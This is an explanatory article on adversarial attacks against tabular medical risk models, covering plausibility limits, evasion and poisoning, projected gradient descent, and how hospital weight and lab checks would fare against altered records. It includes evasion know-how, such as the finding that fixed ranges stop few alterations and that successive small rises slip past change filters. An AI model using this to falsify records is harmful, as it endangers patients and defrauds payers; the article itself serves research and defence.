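# Plausible Limits on Altered Values in Tabular Medical Records

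## How altered records mislead a model, and what a limit on alteration means

Hospitals, insurers and researchers use risk models to estimate, for example, whether a patient has undiagnosed diabetes or will survive a stay in intensive care. Many of these models take a tabular medical record as input, which is one row of named values for a patient or a visit, such as age, weight, blood pressure and diagnosis codes. Each column is a feature. The model computes a number from the row, often a probability, and that number is compared with a cut-off to reach a decision. Someone who changes a value in the row can therefore change the decision without changing the model.

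Someone who alters a medical record can change its values only so far without risking detection. A database may reject a weight of 900 kg, and a nurse may notice that a patient's recorded weight has fallen by a third within days. A plausibility limit is any rule that an altered record must satisfy to pass as a real one. Researchers who attack medical models in experiments define these limits because an attack that depends on a negative age has little relevance to a real hospital.

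An invented model with three features is enough to show the mechanism. It computes

$$z = 0.05\,(\text{age}-60) + 0.03\,(\text{weight}-80) + 0.02\,(\text{systolic}-130), \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where "systolic" is the upper of the two blood pressure readings. A clinic follows up every patient with a risk above 0.5. For a patient aged 66 who weighs 84 kg and has a systolic pressure of 120, z is 0.22 and the risk is 0.555, so the clinic calls. If somebody types 76 in place of 84, z falls to −0.02, the risk falls to 0.495, and nobody calls. The perturbation, meaning the altered row minus the original row, is 8 kg off the weight and nothing else. Real models have more features and less tidy arithmetic, but they share the weakness: the model has only the row, and no patient to compare it with.

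### Who alters a record, and when

Money is the most obvious motive for altering records. Medicare Advantage, the part of the US public insurance programme that private health plans run, pays each plan a monthly sum per member, and pays more for members whose diagnosis codes indicate that they are sicker. For example, a plan receives more for a diabetic patient who also has congestive heart failure (Dowd, 2025, *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*). In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that Kaiser Permanente affiliates would pay $556 million to settle allegations that the group had pressed physicians, from 2009 to 2018, to add diagnoses to records after the visit, often months after (*Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*). The settlement did not determine liability.

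Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that upcoding, or choosing codes for the payment they bring, is arguably already an attack on a reimbursement algorithm. They add that every code in such a record might be truthful while the combination brings an anomalously high payment. Their experiments were on medical images, so the remark about codes is an analogy and not a result. The analogy is a good one because a payment formula that adds up diagnoses is a model that takes a row as its input.

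An insider may alter records for other reasons. Federal prosecutors charged a Houston transplant surgeon with falsifying records in a way that made patients ineligible for donor organs (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records*). He pleaded not guilty (KPRC 2, *Memorial Hermann physician accused of falsifying records to deny patients life-saving care*, 2026). Nobody alleges an attack on a machine-learning model. The case is relevant only because his job included writing in the record, which is the kind of access such an attack would need.

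The remaining possible attacker is a contributor to a shared dataset. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the people who could slip altered rows into training data during ordinary work. They also consider one compromised hospital among many honest ones that train a model jointly. From 41 earlier studies they conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care model however large the dataset is. That figure calls for some caution here, because they analysed language models, image networks and reinforcement-learning agents, none of which is a typical model of tabular records, and because their attack scenarios are hypothetical. Still, November 2025 guidance from a coalition of more than 400 US health-care organisations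 names model poisoning, data corruption and adversarial attacks as threats that need dedicated defences, as *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes.

What these people can achieve depends on when they reach the data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. An evasion attack alters a record before it is fed to a trained model, as in the clinic example. A poisoning attack adds or alters records before training, so that the trained model makes errors on unaltered records. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally except on records that carry a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker plants the trigger in training records and later adds it to the record whose prediction they want to control. NIST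 describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's full workings, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs for submitted records. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that proposed 61 attacks on tabular models: 32 black-box, 23 white-box and 6 in between. A clerk who alters records is closer to a black-box attacker, but white-box results are still useful as an estimate of the worst that could happen.

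### Why "too small to see" fails for a table

Research on evasion developed around images, and its idea of a limit comes from that work. Each pixel's brightness is measured on the same scale, commonly 0 to 255. If an attacker shifts every pixel slightly, the picture looks the same to a person, but the model's answer may flip. A single number, the largest shift of any pixel, describes fairly well what a viewer would miss.

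Anyone who opens a table can read its values exactly, so a weight of 76 can't pass for 84 the way a slightly altered image can pass for the original. Whether the reader objects to a value depends on what else they know. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, an early attempt to apply the idea of imperceptible changes to tables, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) pointed out that features are not interchangeable as pixels are, and that judging a row takes expert knowledge. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, used an example from fraud detection to ask whether changing a payment from 200 to 201 dollars is imperceptible and, if so, at what amount the change becomes perceptible. The question makes even less sense for a category, because changing one diagnosis code is the smallest possible edit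 to that column and can make a healthy patient's record show cancer.

Units add to the problem, because a change of ten is trivial in a platelet count, large in a heart rate and absurd in a body temperature in degrees Celsius. Researchers usually scale the features first, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation (its typical spread across patients), but the new scale is only a statistical convention. A feature that varies widely between patients, such as adult height, may hardly vary at all within one patient.

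Ballet and colleagues tried to preserve the idea of imperceptibility by weighting each change by how closely an expert would look at that feature. In their loan example, an attacker leaves the salary alone and alters the number of pets. Their attack fooled models about 95 percent of the time on three of four credit datasets and 86 percent of the time on the fourth. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as those of a standard image attack but fell on less conspicuous columns. The idea transfers easily to a hospital, where some columns get far more attention than others. The study's main weakness is that they estimated an expert's attention from each feature's correlation with the outcome rather than from what loan officers looked at.

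In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) covered 274 studies and found that about 90 percent of the medical work on adversarial attacks concerned deep learning models trained on images. They attribute this to the definition of an attack as a change that preserves how the data look. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers 53 studies of tabular data but has no category for medicine. It sorts them into general methods, cybersecurity, finance and a small remainder.

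### The permitted set

In place of visibility, work on tables uses explicit rules. Write $x$ for the original row, $x_j$ for its value in feature $j$, and $x'$ for an altered version. The permitted set $P(x)$ contains every altered version that satisfies all the plausibility limits in force:

$$P(x)=\left\{x' :\; \begin{array}{l} l_j \le x'_j \le u_j \ \text{ for every feature } j\\ |x'_j-x_j|\le c_j \ \text{ for every feature } j\\ g_k(x')\le 0 \ \text{ for every rule } k\\ x'_j=x_j \ \text{ for every immutable feature } j \end{array}\right\}$$

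The top line sets the range limits, a lowest value $l_j$ and a highest value $u_j$, which may be the same for everybody or differ by group, as weight limits for children and adults must. The next line sets the change limits, where $c_j$ is the largest acceptable difference from the same patient's true or earlier value. The functions $g_k$ express consistency rules that several features must satisfy together. For example, body mass index must equal weight divided by the square of height, so if a clerk enters a weight of 76 instead of 84 and leaves the index unchanged, the row is inconsistent. An equality like this is written as two inequalities, one in each direction. The last line covers immutable features, such as date of birth, which the analysis assumes the attacker cannot change.

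A database can check a range limit using only the new value, but to check a change limit it also needs an earlier value, which a new patient does not have. Researchers have the original row, so they can impose a change limit on any simulated attack, even where no hospital could. A change limit is meaningless for a poisoned training record that the attacker invented, because there is no true value to measure the change from.

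The usual alternative, inherited from images, is a single bound on all scaled features. With $s_j$ as the scale of feature $j$, it requires

$$\max_j \frac{|x'_j-x_j|}{s_j}\le\varepsilon$$

Mathematicians call the left-hand side the L-infinity norm of the scaled perturbation, and the set of rows that satisfy the bound an L-infinity ball, although it is shaped like a box. Two other norms appear in the cases. The L0 norm counts how many features changed, not by how much. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

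The two approaches can set very different limits for the clinic's patient. Suppose the standard deviations are 15 years for age, 20 kg for weight and 20 mmHg for blood pressure, and the bound $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. Suppose also that a clinician would allow no change in age, a change of 3 kg in weight and a change of 15 mmHg in blood pressure, which varies a lot from hour to hour.

| Feature | Original value | Clinician's limits | Single bound of 0.25 |
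|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 66 | 66 only | 62.25 to 69.75 |
| Weight (kg) | 84 | 81 to 87 | 79 to 89 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 120 | 105 to 135 | 115 to 125 |

The single bound lets the attacker make the patient nearly four years younger but forbids an unremarkable blood pressure. The single bound and the clinician's limits each allow some altered records that the other forbids. The lowest risk an attacker can reach is 0.446 under the single bound and 0.458 under the clinician's limits. Both are below the cut-off, so a study that reported only whether the attack succeeded would show no difference between them.

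Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 34 used norms of this family as an attack objective. Many of the 53 also imposed rules: 38 enforced valid types and ranges, 33 protected immutable features, 28 handled relations between features, and 13 did all three. Researchers who enforced relations explicitly had mostly written them by hand from knowledge of the field. Handwritten rules can let impossible rows through if one is missing, or exclude real patients if one is wrong.

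Kireev and colleagues propose limiting alterations by their cost to the attacker instead of by similarity. They keep a feasible set but replace the distance bound with a budget, in money or effort, and raising a value need not cost the same as lowering it. This suits billing fraud, where both the gain and an audit can be priced. It suits a clerk at a keyboard less well, because typing 67 takes the same two keystrokes as typing 76, and the only real risk is that somebody objects.

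### Searching the set, and training against it

A permitted set defines what an attacker may do. Finding the most damaging row inside it is a separate problem, and for neural networks the standard tool is projected gradient descent. It works with the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that grows as the prediction of a model with parameters $\theta$ gets further from the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the row tells the attacker, for each feature, whether raising or lowering the value would increase the error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the method as one repeated update, here with $P(x)$ as the permitted set:

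$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{P(x)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

The attacker moves every feature by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The step may leave the permitted set, so the operation $\Pi$, called projection, returns the row to the nearest permitted one. Then the attacker computes a new gradient and repeats. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

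The clinic's patient has the correct label "high risk", and the step size is 0.2 standard deviations. The first step changes the age to 63, the weight to 80 and the pressure to 116. Projection onto the clinician's limits restores the age to 66 and the weight to 81 but leaves the pressure at 116. The risk is now 0.512. A second round lowers the pressure to 112 and the risk to 0.493, which is below the cut-off. The search ends after two more rounds, when the pressure reaches its limit of 105.

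If the only constraints are ranges and change limits, projection is clipping, which moves any value outside its interval to the nearer end. Consistency rules make projection harder, because restoring one column may break its relation with another. Some researchers recompute the dependent columns, and others use a logic solver to find a valid row. Categories have no gradient in the ordinary sense, which is one reason 23 of the 61 attacks reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues search by trial instead of using gradients. These searches often use genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate rows.

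Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Instead of fitting the model to the training records as they stand, the developer fits it to the worst permitted version of each:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in P(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over patients, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. If the developer could drive this quantity close to zero, no permitted alteration would fool the model. But nobody can usually compute the inner maximum for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the losses it reached were tightly clustered. They took this as evidence that attacks of this type would not find much higher losses, but granted that isolated worse points might exist. The experiments used small images inside an L-infinity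 ball, so they give little assurance about a table with categories and consistency rules. A certificate avoids the problem because it guarantees mathematically that no alteration within the stated limits can change a prediction or push a model beyond a stated error, whatever search the attacker uses.

All the comparisons in the later cases rest on a small piece of logic. If every row in a set $A$ also belongs to a set $B$, then for one and the same model

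$$\max_{x'\in A}L(\theta,x',y)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in B}L(\theta,x',y)$$

Tighter limits can never make a perfect attacker stronger, because an attacker with more options can ignore the extra ones. A certificate for a large set of allowed alterations therefore also covers any smaller set inside it. However, an attack that succeeds within the large set may fail within the smaller one, because the tighter limits may exclude the altered row it used.

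Published attacks sometimes do better under tighter limits because real algorithms search poorly. A gradient step can stall against a limit while a damaging row sits elsewhere in the set, and a restriction that steers the search toward influential features can improve it. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an attack built around this weakness, which tries gradients first and passes the records on which they fail to a slower genetic search. The inequality also applies only when the model stays the same. If developers train two models against different permitted sets, either may be more robust. Two sets may also overlap without one containing the other, as in the clinic's table, so neither is tighter.

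The scores also depend on which records are counted. The attack success rate is the share of attempted alterations that produce the wrong prediction the attacker wants. Robust accuracy is the share of records the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within the limits. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 records correctly and an attacker flips 40 of those 80. The success rate is 50 percent if the attacker tried only the 80, and the robust accuracy over all 100 records is 40 percent. A researcher who then discards implausible rows changes the count again, either by treating them as failed attacks or by dropping them from the total.

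### Plausible, undetected and harmless

An altered record is plausible if it could belong to a real patient, and undetected if it passes the checks in force. A record is often both or neither, but the Houston case includes an exception. According to the Justice Department, as the news site Law & Crime reported, an entry at the hospital once specified a 300-pound toddler as the required liver donor. An age of two and a weight of 300 pounds are each possible, but not together, and no check had kept the entry out. Checks more often make the opposite error and may flag a real patient whose weight is exceptional.

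Some altered records have plausible values in every column but break a rule that can't be checked from the table alone. For example, Medicare requires the record of a face-to-face visit to support each diagnosis that a plan submits. According to the government's complaint, Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses to add. A row with such a code looks like that of a sick patient, and only a comparison with the visit notes could reveal the problem.

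An alteration is harmless if it leaves the correct prediction unchanged. An alteration that is harmless in this sense can still hurt the patient by causing the model to make a wrong prediction. Changing a recorded weight from 84 kg to 81 kg is harmless for nearly any risk model. Changing it to 45 kg is not, because the record then describes a different person, for whom a different prediction may be correct.

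Researchers study some of these properties far more than others. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that, of the 53 studies they reviewed, 44 dealt with whether an altered row obeys the rules of its domain, 11 with whether it would look realistic to an expert, and 6 with whether the correct label survives. Most published success rates therefore concern rows that would pass checks the researchers wrote themselves.

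Kireev and colleagues hold that an alteration need not preserve the correct label, because an attacker who gets the decision they wanted within their budget is a threat regardless. That is surely right for a hospital, where the patient still weighs 84 kg and still needs the call, whatever the row contains. The argument is less helpful for judging a model, because no model can recover a true weight that is missing from its input unless another column reveals it. When none does, the remedy lies in data entry. Adversarial training makes the problem more serious, because the formula keeps the original label $y$ on every altered row. If the permitted set is wide enough to make a heavy patient look emaciated, the developer is training the model to disregard weight.

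## Which body weights a hospital database would question

How wide a permitted set should be depends on where its limits come from. For body weight, they can come from the many rules researchers already use to decide which values to discard. Researchers need these rules because staff weigh patients often and sometimes mistype the result. The rules were not designed to stop an attacker, but they give a realistic idea of which altered weights would pass.

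### Twelve ways to clean the same weights

Evans, Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Deriving Weight From Big Data*, rebuilt twelve cleaning algorithms from published studies of US veterans and ran them on the same records. These held 1,175,995 weights for 99,958 Veterans Health Administration patients, from the two years before and the two years after a clinic visit in 2016. The raw values ranged from 0 to 674 kg, so any checks the clinics had at data entry did not block a weight of zero.

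Six of the algorithms examine every weight recorded for a patient. The other six come mostly from studies of weight change and keep only weights recorded near set dates, such as the start of a diet programme and six and twelve months later.

| Weights examined | Accepted range | Further rule | Share of weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Body mass index 11 to 70 | At least two weights per patient | 96.3% |
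| All | 23 to 340 kg | Within 3 standard deviations of the mean | 99.5% |
| All | 32 to 318 kg | Close to a fitted straight-line trend | 88.2% |
| All | 34 to 318 kg | Ratios between the patient's own weights | 99.9% |
| All | None | Rolling standard deviation of the patient's weights | 97.5% |
| All | 34 to 272 kg | Distance from the patient's own mean, judged against the spread of their weights | 98.8% |
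| By period | None | Minimum number of weights per patient | 19.3% |
| By period | 32 to 318 kg | Median weight for each quarter | 58.1% |
| By period | None | A weight in each of three periods | 6.1% |
| By period | 34 to 318 kg | Within 90 days of each date | 21.4% |
| By period | 36 to 227 kg | No change above 45 kg between periods | 17.0% |
| By period | 41 to 272 kg at the start | No change above 45 kg during the study | 17.0% |

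The low figures in the bottom half mostly reflect the choice of dates, so an algorithm that kept 17 percent of the weights had not rejected the other 83 percent as implausible. The six algorithms that examine every weight kept between 88.2 and 99.9 percent. The algorithm with a range of 34 to 318 kg and a rule on ratios discarded only 818 weights, about one in 1,400, so the range alone removed at most 818.

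The strictest of the six algorithms assumes that each patient gains or loses weight along a straight line. After it discarded the readings it judged implausible, only 9.4 percent of patients appeared to have lost at least 5 percent of their weight in a year, compared with 13 to 14 percent under every other algorithm. Some of the discarded readings were probably errors and some probably came from patients who lost weight quickly, but Evans and colleagues could not tell which because they had no gold standard, an independent measurement that would show which recorded weights were wrong. The share of weights an algorithm keeps therefore measures how strict it is, not how accurate.

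A rule can also let through values that its wording seems to exclude. Evans and colleagues calculated each patient's weight change over one year and found that both algorithms with a 45 kg change limit had left some larger changes in the data, up to 93 kg under one and 132 kg under the other.

One comparison of algorithms for cleaning weight data recommends a simple cut-off, such as 34 to 318 kg, for studies that need a weight at one point in time. That is reasonable for such studies, since the average weight stayed between 93.3 and 94.8 kg whichever algorithm was used. The limits are so loose because a handful of false weights among a million barely change an average, so researchers have little reason to look for them, whereas an attacker needs to alter only one row.

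### Ranges for body mass index

A body mass index range allows higher weights for taller patients. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data*, accepted values between 12 and 70 in the records of older Floridians with type 2 diabetes, and 99.91 percent of values passed. For someone 1.75 m tall, those limits are equivalent to 37 and 214 kg. *Value of measuring waist circumference in primary care* (2026) used a narrower range of 17 to 50, or 52 to 153 kg at the same height.

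The narrower range would be a poor choice in an obesity clinic. *An electronic health record-enabled obesity database* (Wood, Chu and colleagues, 2012) described 2,028 patients who had weight-loss surgery. At their first clinic visits, their median body mass index was 47.9 and the highest was 94.3. A ceiling of 50 would exclude a large share of these patients, and a ceiling of 70 would still exclude some.

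An altered weight must also agree with the body mass index in the same row, but this check alone offers little protection against false weights. *Documented dietitian consultation in hospitalized underweight adults* (2026) reports hospital records with an index as low as 8.3, which is almost certainly an error. The index matched the recorded weight and height exactly in every record, so the mistake was in the weight or the height. Where software computes the index, a false weight automatically produces a matching index.

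Some plausibility checks apply to a whole database rather than to individual patients. *Evaluating Foundational Data Quality in the National Patient-Centered Clinical Research Network (PCORnet®)* (Qualls, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule for implausible weights used by PCORnet, a US network of research databases. The rule flagged a database only if more than 20 percent of its records fell into the lowest or highest weight category. Three of 62 databases broke the rule at first, and none did after corrections. Such a rule is a sensible way to find a hospital that has mixed up pounds and kilograms, but it won't detect a single altered row.

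### Comparing a weight with the patient's own history

Using the same weight range for every patient leads to two kinds of mistake, and *A statistical quality assessment method for longitudinal observations* (Wang, Belitskaya-Levy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each. A patient who weighs 380 pounds (172 kg) at ten visits in three years will probably fail a population threshold, although the ten readings are consistent. A reading of 120 pounds (54 kg) passes even if the patient weighs 80 pounds (36 kg).

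They compared a population threshold with a score based on the patient's own history, using about 25.4 million weights from the Million Veteran Program, a research cohort of US veterans. The threshold measured how many standard deviations a weight lay from the population mean and flagged it at the 5 percent significance level. The history score compared each weight $y_i$, recorded at time $t_i$, with a weighted average of all the patient's weights:

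$$\bar y_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,y_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=e^{-|t_j-t_i|/\tau}$$

For weight they set $\tau$ to half a year, so a reading six months away counts 37 percent as much as the reading under test. The score is the gap between $y_i$ and the average, divided by its standard error, and they flag the weight at the same 5 percent level.

The two methods rarely flagged the same weights. The threshold alone flagged 8.8 percent of the weights, the history score alone flagged 0.6 percent, and both flagged 0.3 percent. Wang and colleagues found that the threshold flagged every weight of very heavy and very light patients, even when a patient's readings were consistent.

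To find out which method was more often right, two biostatisticians read the records of 100 patients without seeing the scores, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 175 of 16,825 weights to be wrong.

| | Patient's own history | Population threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights that the method flagged | 75.4% | 28.0% |
| Correct weights that the method flagged | 0.3% | 12.9% |
| Flagged weights that were wrong | 71.4% | 2.2% |

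The gap is too wide to dismiss, though the test somewhat favours the history score. The reviewers saw only the recorded numbers, so the comparison measures how well each method agrees with a careful reader, not with the truth. Wang and colleagues also used validation data to tune the score for weight, and drew the 100 patients only from those with at most a fifth of their readings flagged.

Even the better method allows fairly large changes. With the variance set at 210 square pounds for weight, it flags a reading only if it differs by about 13 kg from a long run of closely spaced readings. With a sparser history, the difference must be larger. The method's average also includes later readings, which a researcher has but a clinic does not have on the day of the weighing.

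### Limits on change in laboratories and wards

Hospital laboratories use a simpler version of the same idea, the delta check, which flags a result that differs too much from the patient's previous one. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimación de los límites de cambio (deltacheck) en el laboratorio clínico*, derived limits for 19 blood tests at a 900-bed hospital in Barcelona. They calculated the percentage change between consecutive results, typically three days apart, and set each test's limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The limits for sodium are a fall or rise of 4 percent. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, they are a fall of 25 percent or a rise of 40, and for glucose a fall of 37 percent or a rise of 68.

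The limits for each test are set so that 10 percent of its results fall outside them. That share was chosen to take account of how many flagged results the staff could review, so the limits depend on the laboratory's workload as well as on how much sick people's blood changes.

The pair then applied the limits to 43 reports that staff knew to be faulty, either because fluid from a drip had contaminated the sample or because the blood came from the wrong patient. Every report broke at least one limit. The best single test, potassium, caught 27 of the 42 reports that included it. However, the laboratory's usual review had already caught all 43, so the result doesn't show whether the limits would catch errors that the review misses. The pair also didn't measure false alarms. If five tests each flagged 10 percent of correct results independently, 41 percent of correct five-test reports would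 carry at least one flag. Results from real tests are often correlated, so the true figure is probably lower, but it could still be a burden.

A swapped or contaminated sample disturbs many values at once, so a combination of limits catches it. Somebody who edits one value has to satisfy only that value's limit. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, has one of the tighter limits. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* (2024) set it at a change of 8.5 percent, and about 1 percent of results failed. A false result of 6.3 percent after a true one of 6.8 percent would pass, although the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes is 6.5 percent.

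Even among inpatients in Barcelona, only 46 to 63 percent of results had an earlier one to compare with.

A few systems apply change limits to weight as staff or patients enter it. At Duke University's children's hospital, where doses depend on weight, the ordering software warned the user when a new weight differed by about 10 percent from the last one (Ferranti, Horvath and colleagues, 2011, *Using a computerized provider order entry system*). A weight-loss trial automatically rejected any reading more than 3 percent away from the last accepted one, and accepted 94.9 percent of 181,285 weights. *Development, Challenges, and Evolution of the Log2Lose Intervention for Weight Management* (Shaw, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes this filter as a guard against errors, such as another member of the household using the scale, although the trial paid some participants to lose weight, which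 gave them a motive to cheat. Because every accepted weight becomes the new reference, such a filter limits each change but not the total, and would accept fourteen successive rises of 3 percent, which add up to 51 percent.

### What the limits allow for one patient

An invented model shows how much these differences matter. A patient is 1.75 m tall and weighs 92 kg. The model's log-odds, the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk, are −1 at that weight and rise by 0.03 for every extra kilogram:

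$$\text{risk}(w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-1+0.03\,(w-92))}}$$

The risk is 26.9 percent at the true weight. An attacker who wants to raise the risk enters the highest weight the rule in force allows.

| Limit on the altered weight | Highest accepted weight | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 3% (weight-loss trial) | 94.8 kg | 28.6% |
| Rise of 5% | 96.6 kg | 29.7% |
| Rise of 10% (children's hospital) | 101.2 kg | 32.7% |
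| Rise of 13 kg (history score, many readings) | 105 kg | 35.2% |
| Rise of 45 kg | 137 kg | 58.7% |
| Body mass index of 70 | 214 kg | 93.5% |
| Fixed ceiling of 318 kg | 318 kg | 99.7% |

The 5 percent row shows the change that weight-loss studies commonly count as a success, not a published plausibility rule. A population threshold like the one in the Million Veteran Program study would belong near the 45 kg row. The raw data of Evans and colleagues have a mean of 94.3 kg and a standard deviation of 22.0 kg, so such a threshold would accept any weight from about 51 to 137 kg.

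Under the fixed ceiling, changing this one column can raise the patient's predicted risk from fairly low to near certain, and a researcher who attacked the model with only that limit would conclude that it was defenceless. Under a 5 percent limit, the same attack moves the risk by less than three percentage points. Both results would be correct, but they apply to attackers with very different freedom to change the value, so a success rate means little unless the study also states its limits.

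Tight limits protect some patients better than others. If the clinic acts at a risk of 50 percent, the attacker has to add just over 33 kg to this patient's weight, which none of the first four limits allows. For a patient whose true risk is 49 percent, the attacker has to add only 1.3 kg, which even the 3 percent rule would allow for anyone who weighs more than about 45 kg. The number of patients close to the cut-off can therefore matter as much as the limit.

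### True changes that break the limits

Patients' weights do change by more than 3 or 5 percent, even though the table makes those limits look like the obvious choice. Surgeons remove part of a leg, cancer patients waste away, and people with heart or liver disease gain litres of fluid and lose them again when a doctor changes their drugs. In the trial with the 3 percent filter, staff had to contact participants who had not used the scale for a long time, confirm the new weight and reset the reference by hand.

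*A Smartphone App to Manage Cirrhotic Ascites Among Outpatients* covers 25 people whose liver disease made fluid collect in the abdomen. The app sent 79 weight alerts over 979 patient-days, about one every twelve days per patient. Clinicians acted on 45 of them, for example by adjusting drugs or arranging to drain the fluid, and often explained the others as expected changes. A filter that discarded every sudden weight change as an error would have removed the readings that led clinicians to act.

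Automated checks can also wrongly exclude patients with rare conditions. *An EHR-based framework for modeling growth curves and constructing growth centile charts* (2026) describes an automated cleaning of children's heights that removed the data of three real patients. Two had Marfan syndrome, which makes people unusually tall, and one had Prader-Willi syndrome, which often makes them short. The researchers restored all three after checking the exclusions by hand.

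Knowing more about a patient can reduce false alarms. Wood and colleagues knew when each of their patients had surgery, so they fitted separate trend lines to the weights before the operation, in the first year after it and in later years. They flagged only readings extremely far from the line and checked each one by hand. They removed 58 of 39,823 weights, although few people lose weight faster than these patients did. A single limit on weight change for a whole hospital would be unlikely to do as well.

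Discarding too many values can distort research as well as annoy staff. Without any cleaning, 14.5 percent of the patients in the Million Veteran Program had at some time had a body mass index of 40 or more. The population threshold cut this to 6.7 percent, while the history score left it at about 11 percent. Wang and colleagues concluded that the threshold had probably rejected many correct large values.

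On a ward, false alarms lead people to stop reading alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that clinicians override more than 90 percent of some kinds of medication alert. If staff dismiss warnings about weight at a similar rate, a tight limit on weight will have little effect in practice.

### Mistakes and deliberate changes

The checks described so far are meant to find mistakes, and we can only infer that they would also stop someone who changes a weight on purpose. Typing errors are often easy to spot because they are large. Woolley, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Is it time to stop sweeping data cleaning under the carpet?*, planted false values in a clean set of human weights, so they had the gold standard that studies of real records lack. They multiplied or divided weights by 10, 100 or 1,000, swapped units, reversed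 digits and inserted random numbers up to 500. A method that modelled each individual's growth found more of the errors than fixed cut-offs did, in line with the Million Veteran Program result. But an attacker who knows a check exists would avoid such large changes.

The closest tests against deliberate falsification come from clinical trials, where staff sometimes invent patients. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, created fake patients and ran statistical checks on them. The checks found fakes whose values were all suspiciously close to the average, which no range limit would catch. They missed several others, in some cases because a centre had too few fakes to stand out. The review *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* covers a method that, under some settings, flagged a fraudulent trial centre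 every time with 2 percent false positives, but that method used a whole centre's data.

Tests on digits also need many readings. Steventon, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure*, applied a test from fraud detection to 114,867 weights that heart failure patients had entered by telephone. A fifth of accurately reported whole-number weights should end in 0 or 5, but 38.6 percent did, so they estimated that rounding or a similar habit had affected 18.6 percent of all readings. The test can be used to identify a patient who rounds every day, but not to determine whether a single entry of 95 is false.

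Machine-learning researchers have run anomaly detectors on attacked intensive care records and have built poisoned warfarin records that pass range checks, as later sections describe. But there seems to be no published test of this section's weight checks against a single deliberate change to an otherwise true record, so the conclusions here are inferred from how the rules work. A fixed range would stop almost none of the changes an attacker is likely to want. A comparison with the patient's earlier weights would stop large jumps, if those weights are on record and somebody acts on the flag.

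One experiment has tested whether people notice false readings, though it used live monitors instead of stored records. Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, put 20 intensive care nurses in a simulated ward where an attacker made the monitors show dangerously low blood pressure. Actors played the patients and said they felt well. While the false readings spread from one patient to the next, a few nurses voiced doubts but none stopped trusting the monitors. Twelve of the 20 rejected the readings, but only after all six monitors sounded the alarm together and a colleague who was in on the experiment dropped hints. Four of the other eight went on giving treatment that would have harmed a real patient.

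## Diabetes screening: what standard attacks do to a record when no medical range is set

Early attacks on medical records set no medical limits on the altered values. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks on Deep Predictive Models*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked a neural network that predicted whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. Each of their 37,559 records held 19 vital signs and blood tests for each of 48 hours, or 912 entries. They searched for changes that pushed the model towards the opposite prediction, and penalised the total size of the changes, which leaves most entries untouched. For more than half of the patients correctly predicted to survive, changing about 3 percent of the entries, or about 27 values, made the model predict death.

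None of those entries moved by more than 0.15 on the min-max scale, where 0 is the lowest value in the data and 1 the highest. Before scaling, Sun and colleagues replaced every value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the data (the interquartile range is the width of that middle half). The whole scale is therefore at most four interquartile ranges wide, and 0.15 of it is at most 0.6 of one. If the middle half of heart rates lay between 75 and 95 beats a minute, a heart rate could change by up to 12 beats a minute, which few nurses would question in a single reading.

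They write that they enforced no strict constraints. For example, nothing kept the blood's acidity consistent with its carbon dioxide and bicarbonate, although chemistry links the three. Their main purpose was to show clinicians which measurements most need to be accurate, rather than to study security. Sodium ranked first or second whichever way they pushed the prediction.

Ballet and colleagues, whose loan applicant misreports the number of pets instead of the salary, called their method LowProFool. It looks for the perturbation $r$ that minimises

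$$g(r)=L(\theta,\,x+r,\,t)+\lambda\,\lVert v\odot r\rVert_2$$

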